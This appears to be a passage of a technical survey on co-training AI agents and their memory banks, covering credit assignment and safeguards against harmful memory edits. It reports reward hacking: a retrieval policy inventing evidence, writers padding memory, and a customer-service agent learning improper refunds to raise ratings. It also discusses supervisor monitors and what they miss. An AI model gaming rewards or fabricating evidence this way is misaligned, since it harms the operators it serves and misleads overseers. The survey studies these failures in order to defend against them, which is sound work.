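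That explanation casts doubt on one apparent advantage of freezing, that the bank can move between models. A bank built by Gemini 3 Pro raised Qwen3-235B's score on the exam from 15.0% to 53.1%. The researchers attribute the gain to general problem-solving patterns, but the bank was built from the same set of questions, so it may mostly have supplied answers.

### The case for training everything together

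Training one part at a time can produce parts that do their own jobs well but work poorly together. For example, a writer rewarded for coverage may learn to keep nearly everything, while a reader trained on short notes may never learn to handle long ones. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* for CoMAM, a system that trains three language models. One extracts important passages from a conversation, another summarises the user's preferences, and the last selects from both kinds of memory and answers a question. CoMAM builds a new memory from each conversation and has no procedure for editing it later.

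In the main comparison, each model earned a reward for its own job and a shared reward for a correct final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on PersonaMem, a test of personalised conversation, for three conversation history lengths, measured in tokens.

| Training | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| One model at a time | 57 | 61 | 59 |
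| Together, equal shared reward | 62 | 65 | 63 |
| Together, weighted shared reward | 64 | 70 | 66 |

The full system beats training one model at a time by an average of 7.7 points. Training the models together with an equal shared reward accounts for 4.3 of those points, and another 3.3 came from weighting the reward toward models whose own scores best tracked the final result. The paper's main equation applies these weights to the shared reward, but its algorithm listing applies them to each model's own reward, so the exact method is unclear. The results are averages of at least three runs, with no reported spread, and each test used 100 or 200 questions.

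The losing schedule trained each model while the others stayed fixed, but it did not keep returning to each one, so it is closer to the two-stage training in *CoEvo-Mem* than to alternating training. Simultaneous updates also beat the two-stage schedule in *CoEvo-Mem*, by 1.4 points on average. Both studies indicate that the parts need to keep adapting to each other. Mao and colleagues did not test whether repeated turns would have done as well as joint training.

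Joint training was also faster. It converged in 68, 350 and 310 steps at the three lengths, while separate training took 170, 790 and 615. The totals for separate training are corrected here because the paper adds them up incorrectly in two of the three cases. Each step took about the same amount of computation with either method, because even a frozen model has to run for the system to produce an answer and a reward.

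*SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to training a policy while its memory accumulates. Its model solves mathematics problems and factual questions by writing small programs, called tools, which persist across tasks in a graph that records which tools follow which. After each training iteration, the system adds the highest-scoring new tools and merges those with similar names and descriptions. The policy's weights change during the same iterations, so the policy and the memory don't alternate in long turns.

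SEARL also uses the memory to assign credit when it trains the policy. It keeps GRPO's usual advantage for the whole attempt and adds a second that compares only steps using the same tool, or tools similar enough to merge. If two attempts call the same search tool and one then earns more reward, the two calls get different advantages, even if they occurred at different stages.

SEARL averaged 42.4% over seven tests, compared with 36.7% for GRPO without the tool memory. It did much better on some multi-step questions, scoring 30.4% against 16.0% on Bamboogle, but worse on two of the three mathematics tests. Its reward during training also stayed above GRPO's. These results show that training a policy while its persistent bank is also changing can work.

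It does not show that joint training caused the gain. Performance falls when the ablations remove the step-by-step rewards or the grouping by tool, and it falls most without the grouping. But no ablation freezes the tool graph while the policy trains, or the policy while the graph grows, so the gain could come from better credit assignment or simply from having tools.

The reward may also encourage clutter, because the model earns credit for creating any tool in the correct format. Feng and colleagues report that many tools were too trivial for other models to reuse, which they attribute to their model's small size. They also acknowledge that the model may still hack the reward in superficial ways.

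### Choosing a schedule

Training in repeated turns has the best direct support. It beat simultaneous training in every comparison, narrowly for a retriever and its bank and by a wide margin for the robot. It makes most sense when attempts take little time or compute, or when the policy might learn to ignore a memory that is still undeveloped. The turns should be short enough that each part trains several times, and the part that reads the memory should probably train last. None of these studies varied the length of a turn, so there is no good basis for choosing between lengths such as 500 updates and a full pass through the tasks.

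Training in turns doesn't correct a bad reward. MemCoRL also alternated between its two policies, and its retrieval policy learned to invent evidence while the answer policy was frozen. Freezing one part may even make it easier for the other to learn to exploit it, because the frozen part doesn't change.

Joint updates are a reasonable choice when attempts take a lot of time or compute, or when the system builds a new memory for each task, as CoMAM does. The evidence for them is clearly stronger than the evidence for training each part once and then combining the parts. Joint updates have also worked with a persistent memory bank in SEARL and Complementary RL, although Complementary RL updates its two models on independent schedules and needed several other measures to stay stable.

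Freezing the model is the safest option if it already succeeds fairly often and its tasks are similar. The values in the bank then have a fixed target, and a bad entry can't train lasting bad behavior into the weights. If the model lacks a basic skill, better entries are unlikely to make up for it, and the weights will have to change.

The preference for training in turns is still an extrapolation for agents that combine a trained policy with a persistent, edited memory bank. *CoEvo-Mem* has such a bank but never trains the policy, while T2Mem trains the policy but erases its memory after each episode.

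## How can the reward show whether a memory helped?

A training schedule sets when the writer and the policy learn, but it can't show which of them earned a reward. If an agent succeeds more often after a round of training, the writer may have stored a better entry, the retriever may have picked a better one, or the reader may have improved at using the entries it gets. The latest tasks may also have been easier. If the writer is rewarded for progress that the reader made, training reinforces whatever the writer stored at the time.

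Testing every combination of old and new versions of the parts on the same tasks separates some of these causes. The success rates here are invented.

| | Old reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|
| Old writer | 40% | 50% |
| New writer | 44% | 62% |

Replacing only the writer adds 4 points, replacing only the reader adds 10, and replacing both adds 22, which is 8 more than the two separate gains combined. The new writer therefore adds 4 points with the old reader and 12 with the new one, so no single number describes its contribution.

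### Two trained models and one score

In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train two models, a writer and a reader, that together answer questions about long conversations. For each new piece of information, the writer adds an entry to the memory bank, updates one, deletes one or makes no change. The reader receives 60 retrieved entries, picks out the relevant ones and answers the question. The reward for both models is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

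The writer trains first, while a frozen reader answers from the edited bank. After the writer finishes training, the reader trains on banks that the writer maintains. Yan and colleagues mention alternating phases, but they describe only one phase for each model. In the writer's phase, each example starts from a temporary bank that GPT-4o-mini built from earlier turns, so the writer never trains on a bank built from its own past edits.

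Fei and colleagues' Hy-Memory report criticises Memory-R1 for confounding the writer's effect with that of a reader that is also learning. This doesn't apply to the writer's training, because the reader's weights are fixed while the writer earns its rewards. The same confound does affect the final results. The table shows tests of LLaMA-3.1-8B trained with GRPO. F1 measures word overlap, while the judge score is a language model's assessment of the meaning.

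| Version | F1 | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Only the reader trained | 37.5 | 52.9 |
| Only the writer trained | 33.0 | 59.9 |

F1 falls by 12.0 points when the reader isn't trained and by 7.5 when the writer isn't, so training the reader matters more by that measure. By the judge score, training the writer matters more (9.8 points against 2.8). With PPO, an older training algorithm, training the reader raised F1 from 32.5 to 41.0 but lowered the judge score from 59.4 to 57.5.

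Answer length probably explains much of this. An exact-match reward trains the reader to answer in a few words, which raises F1 even if the reader doesn't understand the entries any better. When Yan and colleagues used the judge score as the reader's reward in PPO, the judge score rose to 63.6 and F1 fell to 33.7. The reader had started answering yes-or-no questions with a full sentence of explanation.

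The gain from training the reader also depended on which writer it was paired with. Training the reader added 10.1 points of F1 with the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the writer and 19.7 points with GPT-4o-mini.

### How Hy-Memory divides the credit

A reward for answers also gives no information about stored facts that no question covers, and a long conversation may contain hundreds of facts but only a few questions. Fei and colleagues therefore generate many more questions and use them to score each part of the conversation separately. They train only the writer and keep the reader and the judge frozen. The writer works inside one of three existing memory frameworks (Mem0, MemOS or their own, also called Hy-Memory), and the memory bank persists through a sequence of conversations.

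Training divides each conversation into chunks of about ten turns and processes up to five chunks at a time, which together form a window.

1. Eight attempts start from identical copies of the memory bank, and each edits only its own copy.
2. When an attempt has finished the window, the framework retrieves entries for each question, and the frozen reader answers from those entries alone.
3. The frozen judge grades each answer from 0 to 1 against a reference and a marking guide. The reader never sees the reference, and the judge never sees the retrieved entries.
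4. The training algorithm compares the eight attempts at each chunk and updates the writer.
5. The bank with the highest total score becomes the starting point for the next window.

Some questions test a single chunk, such as whether an exact version number survived or whether the writer turned "not allergic" into "allergic". The model that prepares these questions receives the full chunk and a list of facts from the two chunks before it, so it can identify what is new and what a phrase like "that project" refers to. Its work was vaguer when it received the entire history, and each fact it extracted contained 59% more numbers when it had only the two earlier chunks as background.

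Other questions need evidence from several chunks. For these, the judge also gets a list of the facts that each chunk contributed, and it grades each chunk separately. For example, if a question asks how a budget changed between March and May and the answer gives only the May figure, the judge gives 1 to the chunk with the May figure and 0 to the chunk with the March figure. A single grade would have given both writes the same score.

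A trap is a question about something the writer should not have stored, such as the assistant's routine encouragement. The right answer is that memory contains no record of it. If the writer stored the encouragement, the framework can retrieve it and the reader gets the question wrong.

The last component is a penalty for growth, based on how many tokens the bank gained relative to the length of the chunk. Growth up to a lower limit is free, and growth beyond an upper limit incurs the full penalty. Let x be the position between the two limits, from 0 to 1. The penalty and the chunk's combined score are then:

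```
penalty = (e^(3x) − 1) / (e^3 − 1)

score   = recall + 2 × outcome − 0.3 × penalty
```

Recall is the average grade on the chunk's own questions, including any trap. Outcome is the chunk's average grade on questions that span several chunks. The penalty rises slowly at first, reaching 0.18 halfway between the limits. The penalty counts tokens because a writer could evade a limit on entries by making each entry longer.

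### One chunk, scored twice

Suppose a user raises a project's budget from $4,000 to $6,500, and the assistant replies with praise. Attempt A stores one sentence about the budget in memory, while attempt B stores the whole exchange.

| | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions about the chunk | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Trap about the praise | 1 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Outcome | 0.8 | 0.8 |
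| Penalty | 0 | 0.18 |
| Score | 2.475 | 2.295 |

If the eight attempts average 2.40 at this chunk with a standard deviation of 0.10, A's advantage is +0.75 and B's is −1.05. Training then makes A's write more likely and B's less likely. B may still get a positive advantage at the next chunk, because the algorithm computes a separate baseline for each position. Ordinary GRPO would give all of B's writes the same advantage.

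A wins this comparison only because of the trap. Without it, recall would be 0.833 for A and 1 for B, and B would win by 2.545 to 2.433. But about 85% of chunks in the training data have no trap, since there are 8,599 traps for 57,616 chunks and at most one per chunk. In coding conversations, only about 3% of chunks have one.

Without a trap, only the growth penalty directly lowers the reward when the agent stores too much, and it lowers it by at most 0.3. Getting one more of three questions right adds 0.33, so the penalty alone may not stop the agent from padding its memory.

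### Credit that reaches the wrong write

At the first chunk of a window, all eight attempts edit identical banks, so a difference in score reflects the new writes and chance. By the fourth chunk, each attempt has its own bank, and one may score higher because its earlier edits left less clutter. *Memory-R2* (2026) addresses this by also rerunning parts of the conversation from a shared memory state. Hy-Memory restores a common bank only at the start of each window.

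Its formula can also penalize the wrong write for a deletion. The reader answers the questions after the whole window has been processed. If the write at chunk 4 deletes a correct entry from chunk 1, the reader fails the questions about chunk 1, and chunk 1's score falls even though its write was good. Chunk 4's score may not change. The damaged bank is less likely to carry over to the next window, but the writer gets no training signal against the deletion.

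Training cannot penalize mistakes from earlier windows. If the writer records the wrong allergy and a question exposes the error ten windows later, training cannot discourage the original write. Fei and colleagues accept this limit because a writer in ordinary use also has to work with its own past mistakes. They also acknowledge that recovering a fact doesn't prove that a particular write led to the answer, since another entry might contain the same fact.

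### What the benchmark results can show

Fei and colleagues compared memory writers while keeping the retriever, reader and judge the same. Each figure is the average of six measures on a fixed 20% sample of the benchmarks.

| Framework | Base model | Hy-Memory writer | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 40.20 | 54.02 | 53.43 |
| Hy-Memory | 50.39 | 60.55 | 60.53 |
| MemOS | 49.05 | 50.51 | 50.50 |
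| EverMemOS (not used in training) | 50.98 | 56.89 | 54.04 |
| Mean | 47.66 | 55.49 | 54.62 |

The trained writer has only about 3 billion parameters active at a time, so matching Claude Opus 5 is a strong result. But two of its four leads are effectively ties, at 0.01 and 0.02 points. Its lead on EverMemOS is better evidence that the skill carries over to a new framework. The trained writer also did worse than the base model on some tests, which the averages don't show. On EverMemOS, it scored 76 on LongMemEval, which tests memory of past chats, while the base model scored 81.

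The results don't show how much the reward design contributed. Before reinforcement learning, the writer was trained by distillation to match a larger model's probabilities on the writer's own outputs. The comparison doesn't include the writer after distillation alone, so distillation may account for much of the 7.8-point gain. Fei and colleagues also report no ablations of the reward's components or of the separate advantage for each chunk.

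### Testing an edit on related tasks

Hy-Memory's questions check whether an agent can recover a fact. For a lesson about how to do something, a better test is whether the agent does better on the next task with the lesson than without it. *UMEM* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into the writer's reward. It trains a small writer while the reader, Qwen3-8B, stays frozen. The memory bank persists and changes throughout training.

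After each task, the writer proposes eight edits to the bank. The system tests each edit on the three most similar tasks in the training set, not on the task that produced it. The frozen reader attempts those tasks with and without the edit, and the benefit on each one is:

```
benefit = success with edit − success without edit
          + (1 − length with edit / length without edit)   only if both succeed
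```

Success is 1 or 0, and length refers to the reader's attempt. The edit's reward is its average benefit over the three tasks, plus 1 if the output follows the required format. Suppose an edit turns one failure into a success and one success into a failure, and shortens a third attempt, which already succeeded, by 20%. The benefits are +1, −1 and +0.2, which average about 0.07. The system adds the edit with the highest reward to the bank.

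The reader attempts each task with and without the edit, so the writer gets no credit for tasks the reader could already do. Complementary RL did worse when its writer's reward was the improvement over memory-free attempts, but that reward compared small groups of randomly sampled attempts. UMEM's reader answers without random sampling, which removes one large source of noise. Testing eight edits on three tasks takes 24 runs, plus three without any edit, so the method requires a lot of computation.

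Ye and colleagues give an example of the kind of lesson they want. An agent in ALFWorld had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. Without memory, it moved the cloth back and forth until its 30 steps ran out and never cleaned it. With memory entries about cleaning plates, knives and pans, it washed the cloth and finished in 13 steps.

Their ablations moderately support testing on related tasks. Training without related tasks lowered GPT-5.1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 51.7% to 41.7%, a drop of six problems out of 60. GPT-5.1's other five scores fell by 1.0 to 3.7 points. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, the success rate on ALFWorld rose slightly, from 50.8% to 53.0%. Testing on one or five related tasks mostly gave lower scores than testing on three.

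Because the reward is an average, it can hide harm. Ignoring length, an edit that fixes two tasks and breaks a third earns 0.33, the same as an edit that fixes one task and leaves the other two unchanged. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* notes that UMEM reports only the mean benefit, not how widely the benefits vary.

The trained writer also helped readers it had not been trained with. Compared with the same 4-billion-parameter writer before training, it raised the average score by 3.9 points for Qwen3-8B and by 4.6 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the writer built each reader's bank from that reader's own attempts, so this test does not show that one finished bank would work for all three.

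### Comparing an answer with and without memory

The same kind of comparison can show whether an old entry still helps. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies stored facts, such as a user's commute, that go out of date without anyone telling the system. Its router decides whether to put a stored fact into the prompt. The router doesn't change the language model's weights or the entries, and the memory bank refreshes only in occasional batches.

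The reward alone would be a misleading signal for the router, because a wrong answer may mean that the fact was stale or just that the question was hard. The router therefore uses the reward with memory minus the reward without it. If the model answers wrongly both with and without memory, the difference is zero and the memory isn't penalized. When delayed feedback arrives, the system can generate the missing answer, with or without memory, in the background and grade it against the same feedback.

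If the system can't run the second answer, it can sometimes withhold memory at random and estimate the difference from the answers it actually gave. With p as the probability of using memory on a given question, the estimate is:

```
 reward / p          if the agent used memory
−reward / (1 − p)    if it did not
```

This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If p is 0.95 and every answer succeeds, the estimate is 1.05 for each answer with memory and −20 for each answer without it. Across 30 test settings, average accuracy was 71.6% with paired answers and 68.9% with this estimate, while harmful uses of stale memory rose from about 24 to 31 per run. Part of this decline in performance comes from the random choices themselves, which sometimes override a good decision.

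Late feedback was a bigger problem. In a bank of 16 facts, the router beat the better of two simple rules by 5.8 points on questions where the rules disagreed, when feedback arrived one question later. With a delay of 96 questions, it was 24.4 points behind. The router's default version withholds a fact until it has evidence that the fact helps, so it left most facts unused. A version that fell back on recent results for other facts still led by 6.2 points.

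Kang and colleagues generated each answer once and reused it in every comparison, so the effect of a memory on a question never varied. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* measured how much that effect varies. The researchers paired 60 records of web pages that an agent had visited with later questions, making 1,157 pairs. The reader, gpt-oss-120b, answered each question with and without its paired record, and both prompts contained the same four unrelated records. Nothing was trained, and the set of records never changed.

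Records that contained the answer raised accuracy from 11.5% to 46.0%. On average, the same record's benefit was 0.33 higher for questions it answered than for similar questions it did not (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46). This confirms that the method detects a benefit when there is one. In the study's two tests on coding benchmarks, the records had no measurable effect.

Single comparisons were much less reliable than the average. When the researchers paired records with random questions, adding the record corrected 11.8% of the wrong answers and made 14.5% of the right ones wrong. Some of these records contained useful information, but many of the changes were probably reactions to a different prompt. Moving the record to another position changed whether it helped, hurt or made no difference for 10% of pairs. When the researchers repeated 1,124 identical requests without the record a day later,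 82 got a different reward.

A reward based on one such comparison would therefore credit many entries for improvements that happened by chance. UMEM's averaging over three tasks reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, even when the reader uses no random sampling.

The researchers then repeated the test with a second reader, gemma-4-31B-it. The advantage of answer-bearing records was larger, at 0.60, but the original reader's figure had risen to 0.50 in a later session, so the change of reader may explain only a little of the increase. The two readers agreed only moderately on individual pairs, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The record changed the result for at least one reader in 105 pairs, and both readers benefited in 55 of these.

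### Why one reader benefits and another doesn't

A memory entry often reflects the abilities and habits of the model whose attempts produced it. A large model might record that a problem can be solved with one long substitution, which a small model then attempts and gets wrong. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two frozen Qwen2.5 models and memory banks built beforehand. The scores are percentages of mathematics problems (MATH500) and programming problems (HumanEval) solved.

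| Reader | Memory | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 52.2 | 42.7 |
| 7B | From the 7B model's attempts | 60.0 | 42.7 |
| 7B | From the 32B model's attempts | 50.6 | 34.1 |
| 32B | None | 63.8 | 68.3 |
| 32B | From the 32B model's attempts | 69.6 | 79.3 |

Lessons from the 32B model's attempts raised its own programming score by 11 points but lowered the 7B model's by almost 9. A reward based on programming scores would have reinforced these lessons if measured with the 32B model and discouraged them if measured with the 7B model. The same lessons slightly helped the 7B model on two other benchmarks. Chang and colleagues got better results by comparing both models' attempts at the same problem and storing what distinguished the successful attempts from the failed ones. With that memory, the 7B model scored 67.0% on MATH500 and 74.4% on HumanEval.

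Other studies found less conflict. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, though they did best with their own. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters gained more from other models' memories than from its own.

Facts from conversations seem to transfer more easily than lessons about method, since a date or a name does not depend on how a model reasons. *ContextFact* (2026) tested every combination of five writers and five readers on questions about long conversations. Changing the writer while keeping the same reader moved accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, compared with 6.8 to 8.1 points for changing the reader while keeping the same memory bank. If the writer's reward in such a system were raw accuracy, a change of reader could easily hide an improvement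 in the writing. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) found that different readers did well on different types of question with the same memory, so the best use of a bank can also vary.

Rosetta Memory, the system that passes notes between models, accounts for differences in ability by comparing each model's score with its score when using simple, unprocessed notes. But Yang and colleagues use this comparison only to give more practice to the models that benefit least. They still use the final score to choose which notes the writer should imitate, so a poor note can get credit for a strong model's success.

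### What a frozen reader gives up

Freezing the reader removes the largest of these confusions. If the tasks and the retrieval method are also fixed, a lasting change in the score must come from the memory bank. But if the policy is also training, the frozen reader becomes an outdated copy of it, and the writer learns to help a model the agent no longer uses.

Suppose the frozen reader, like the agent with the cloth, often forgets to clean objects. A reminder to clean them raises its success rate by 40 points. Advice on where to look for objects raises it by only 5, because the reader usually still fails at the cleaning step. The current policy has learned to clean without being told, so it gains nothing from the reminder and 15 points from the search advice. A writer rewarded through the frozen reader will keep producing reminders. In SAGE's theorem, the feedback error b grows as the policy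 becomes less like the reader used to measure the reward.

A developer can replace the frozen reader with a fresh copy of the policy at intervals. Each replacement also shifts the scores, so a jump at that point could be mistaken for better writing. Running both the old and new readers on the old and new banks for one round would separate the effect of the new reader from that of the writing, as in the four-way comparison of writers and readers. The right interval is unknown. Frequent replacement brings back the moving target, but the writer may specialise in an old policy's weaknesses if the reader stays frozen too long.

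## How can harmful edits be blocked, noticed and undone?

A developer may not want an entry even when the reward correctly measures how much it raises the score. Suppose a company trains a customer service agent on satisfaction ratings, and the writer proposes the lesson "Offer a refund to unhappy customers." The company allows refunds only for faulty or wrong items. The lesson would still pass a reward-based test of usefulness, because customers who get refunds give high ratings, as in Shao and colleagues' refund cases. To block it, the developer has to check something other than the rating.

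### Before the writer stores the lesson

Suppose five records each show an unhappy customer giving a high rating after a refund. If the agent made four of those refunds after reading about the first, the records are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, a checker between the writer and the memory bank that looks for this problem.

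1. It groups similar observations into one candidate lesson and keeps track of the source, prompt and earlier events behind each.
2. It estimates how much independent support the lesson has. Observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event do not count as separate votes.
3. It searches for counterevidence and checks whether the lesson claims more than the evidence covers.
4. It promotes the lesson to the bank, rejects it, or sends it to a person for review.

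In the refund example, step 3 might find an unhappy customer who was satisfied with a replacement. It might also show that all five customers had received the wrong item, which would support only a narrower lesson.

Qi and colleagues did not train a model, and they tested only the decision to write to the memory bank, not how an agent later uses the bank. On synthetic cases built around the signals GovMem checks for, 4.0% of the lessons it promoted were unsafe, compared with 59.7% for a rule that counts repetitions. A harder test used 120 candidate lessons from the researchers' own project records, and human labellers judged 67 of them safe to store.

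| Rule | Promoted | Unsafe share of those promoted | Safe lessons promoted | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 120 | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Check source and scope | 105 | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| Review all evidence that isn't independent | 61 | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 31 | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

The figure of 61 is calculated from the reported rates. GovMem's 3.2% error rate reflects a single mistake, which occurred among the 35 candidates held out from development. GovMem promoted only nine of those, so its error rate on them was 11.1%, with an uncertainty range of 0% to 37.5%. The simpler rule of reviewing all evidence that isn't independent was about as safe, needed 59 reviews instead of 83, and promoted nearly twice as many safe lessons. GovMem's main advantage over it is a more detailed record of the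 reasons for each decision.

GovMem's approach did much worse on a harder set of outside data. Qi and colleagues took 133 candidate lessons from coding agents, and human reviewers found none of them safe to store automatically. An earlier version of GovMem's rule had promoted 72 of them. The researchers chose many of the candidates because they already looked suspicious, so these figures don't give an error rate. But all 11 candidates that had passed an extra check for verified evidence also failed review, mostly because routine output from testing software had looked like proof.

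GovMem needs a reliable history of each observation. Even with one, it can approve the refund lesson if the evidence is independent. If fifty unrelated customers each gave a high rating after a refund, the claim that refunds raise ratings is true and well supported. The only reason not to act on it is the company's refund policy, so the checker needs access to that policy. Co-adaptation makes independence harder to establish, because every attempt comes from some version of the same agent, and a habit in its weights shows up even in attempts that read no memory.

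### When the retriever returns it

A lesson that suited one customer may not suit the next, so lessons can be checked a second time when they are retrieved. In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) train the policy to make this check itself. A single 7-billion-parameter model acts, writes lessons and judges those it retrieves. Its memory bank starts empty and persists through training, so the policy and the bank both change. GRPO rewards whole attempts, with 10 points for success and up to 0.1 for following the required format, so the model's lesson-writing changes only as a by-product.

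Each memory entry holds a lesson and the situation it came from. During a task, the policy can retrieve the three closest entries, compare their situations with the current one, and write short guidance adapted to it. If none applies, the policy rejects them and relies on its own reasoning. In one WebShop example, an entry advised buying a product once it met every requirement. The policy followed this advice for a shirt at $19.99. When the researchers changed the price to $59.99, above the customer's $50 limit, the policy rejected the entry and went back to searching.

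The table gives success rates for the trained policy with parts of the process removed at test time.

| At test time | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt or reject entries | 85.2 | 85.9 | 75.6 |
| Use entries word for word | 79.6 | 82.4 | 74.6 |
| Let an untrained model adapt them | 77.7 | not tested | 71.8 |
| No memory | 83.0 | 83.0 | 73.6 |

On ALFWorld, the agent scored lower with unadapted memory entries than with no memory, and lower still when an untrained model adapted them. Learning to adapt entries therefore matters, but the finished memory bank adds only 2 to 3 points over no memory. Most of the gain comes from training the model's weights, since GRPO without memory reached 76.4% on ALFWorld and 66.1% on WebShop. Some of that gain may come from a short supervised stage at the start, which used examples written by GPT-5.1. The no-memory scores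 for all six task types are identical in both ALFWorld tests, so the paper may report one test twice.

Direct tests of the filter are less encouraging. Wu and colleagues changed one detail in situations where an entry applied, so that the entry no longer did. On ALFWorld, the rejection rate rose only from 0.6% to 6.4%, and the policy left the entry unchanged in 37.3% of cases. On WebShop, the policy rejected 78.8% of the entries that no longer applied, but also 72.1% of those that did.

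This check needs the original situation, such as "customer received the wrong colour", and an accurate view of the current one to judge the refund lesson. It can miss an improper lesson that fits the situation. The policy learns what to accept from task success, so if the company rewards satisfaction ratings, training will teach the policy to accept refund advice and adapt it skilfully to each customer.

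Stricter filters can also reject useful entries. *TRACE* (2026), which checks whether entries are still valid when the agent retrieves them, warns that it can suppress useful ones when records of their origin are incomplete. It recommends showing the reason for each rejection, keeping logs, and letting authorised users restore entries.

### After the agent has used it

Once the agent has acted on the lesson, the developer can compare what happened with what the company wanted. The comparison needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the rating, such as an accountant's judgement of whether each refund was allowed. Checking only the agent's later actions can miss the harm. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) gave agents plausible but wrong memories and found that many later returned to actions like those they took without memory, but still did worse on the task. Similarly, a service agent might pay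 an improper refund and then follow the correct procedure for the rest of the conversation.

An audit after use can miss rare or slow harm. If customers start inventing complaints to get refunds, the losses may not show up in the accounts until weeks later, after the lesson has shaped thousands of training attempts.

### Measuring drift in the bank

An acceptable lesson can also become harmful through later edits, as when "Refund unhappy customers who received the wrong item" loses its condition. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a way to measure such drift as part of a framework called Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM). An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift is then:

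```
drift = 1 − cosine similarity( embedding of the current memory,
                               embedding of the true record )
```

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a similarity of 0.92 means a drift of 0.08. In practice, an unedited log of raw observations is used in place of the true record. The drift score may barely change for the refund lesson, because the versions with and without the condition share most of their words and subject. A score for the whole bank would change even less.

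SSGM proposes four controls around this measure. A check before writing rejects updates that contradict a protected set of core facts. A filter at retrieval blocks entries that the user isn't allowed to see or that have gone unused for too long. An append-only log keeps the raw observations, and a periodic reconciliation either corrects the memory bank against that log or rolls the bank back.

None of this has been tested. Lam and colleagues present a design and three hypotheses for others to test. They also prove that if each edit adds at most a fixed error, drift depends on the number of edits since the last reconciliation, not the total. With an error of 0.002 per edit, 400 edits could add an error of 0.8, but reconciling every 50 edits would keep the error accumulated since then below 0.1. The proof assumes that reconciliation restores the bank to a small, constant error, which is difficult.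 Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the checks would slow the agent down and might reject real changes, such as a customer's new address.

The write check would stop the refund lesson only if the core facts included the refund policy. Reconciliation might restore the lost condition, but if the log is full of improper refunds with high ratings, the broad lesson will match the log.

### A supervisor outside the loop

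A separate model can also monitor training. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a frozen supervisor model to AZR and R-Zero, two systems in which a model writes its own tasks and learns to solve them. The supervisor reviews tasks, plans, reasoning, outputs and results, and describes problems without giving solutions. A summary of its comments goes into the prompt for the next training step. Both systems update the model's weights and a persistent pool of tasks, but neither trains with a memory bank of lessons.

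The researchers then tested the trained models on 41 cases adapted from Shao and colleagues' work, each with a biased history in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model resisted the history.

| Model | Before self-training | After, no supervision | After, fixed safety prompt | After, ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder-3B | 53.7 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| AZR-7B | 56.1 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
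| AZR-Coder-7B | 58.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| AZR-Coder-14B | 73.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| R-Zero-4B | 56.1 | 29.3 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero-8B | 61.0 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |

Self-training lowered resistance in five of the six models, although none of the training involved customer histories. ANCHOR beat the fixed safety prompt every time, by a wide margin for the two R-Zero models but by only one or two cases for the AZR models. Even with ANCHOR, three models ended up less resistant than before self-training.

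The refund lesson remained difficult. Even the best result, for R-Zero-8B, was 100% in finance but 40% in customer service. The supervisor was also told in advance to look for this behaviour, because its rules list unnecessary compensation, such as refunds, as a form of reward hacking. A supervisor needs to see the agent's plans and results, and it may miss exploits that its rules don't describe. Its comments also leave the reward unchanged, so training can keep reinforcing the behaviour it criticises.

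### Why deleting the entry is not enough

Suppose the refund lesson gets past every check, and the developer finds it 560 training steps later. Removing all of its text can be difficult. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested whether memory systems delete information when a user asks. Several had no way to delete what they had stored, and others could delete only the entries their search found. *Authority Before Utility* (2026) adds that deleted content can survive in summaries and copies. To find these, the system needs to record each entry's provenance, meaning the episodes and earlier entries it came from.

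Deleting a memory entry leaves the policy's weights unchanged. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a medical model forget 100 exam questions that were also in its persistent memory. The model originally answered 89.3% of them correctly. Deleting the questions and everything derived from them from memory, with the weights frozen, lowered this to 85.7%. Also training the weights to give uncertain answers to those questions lowered it to 73.0%. Much of the remaining accuracy probably came from general medical knowledge, since the model did about as well on questions it had never seen. The experiment shows that weights can supply an answer after its memory entry is gone, but it doesn't measure how much a policy learns from reading an entry during training.

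Retraining a model's weights to make it forget something can create new faults. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), models that had unlearned a fact made up answers instead of declining to respond. Restoring a copy of the system saved before the edit may be safer.

Undoing a harmful edit is fairly easy if only the memory bank has to be restored. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole memory at every write and can restore any version by its number. Finding the right version from a plain-language request is much less reliable. On two test sets, the system chose the right version first in 20.5% and 33.4% of cases. A training system should therefore label each version with its training step. ChronoMem also discards all later versions after a rollback, so a developer should copy them beforehand to keep a record of how the harmful lesson spread.

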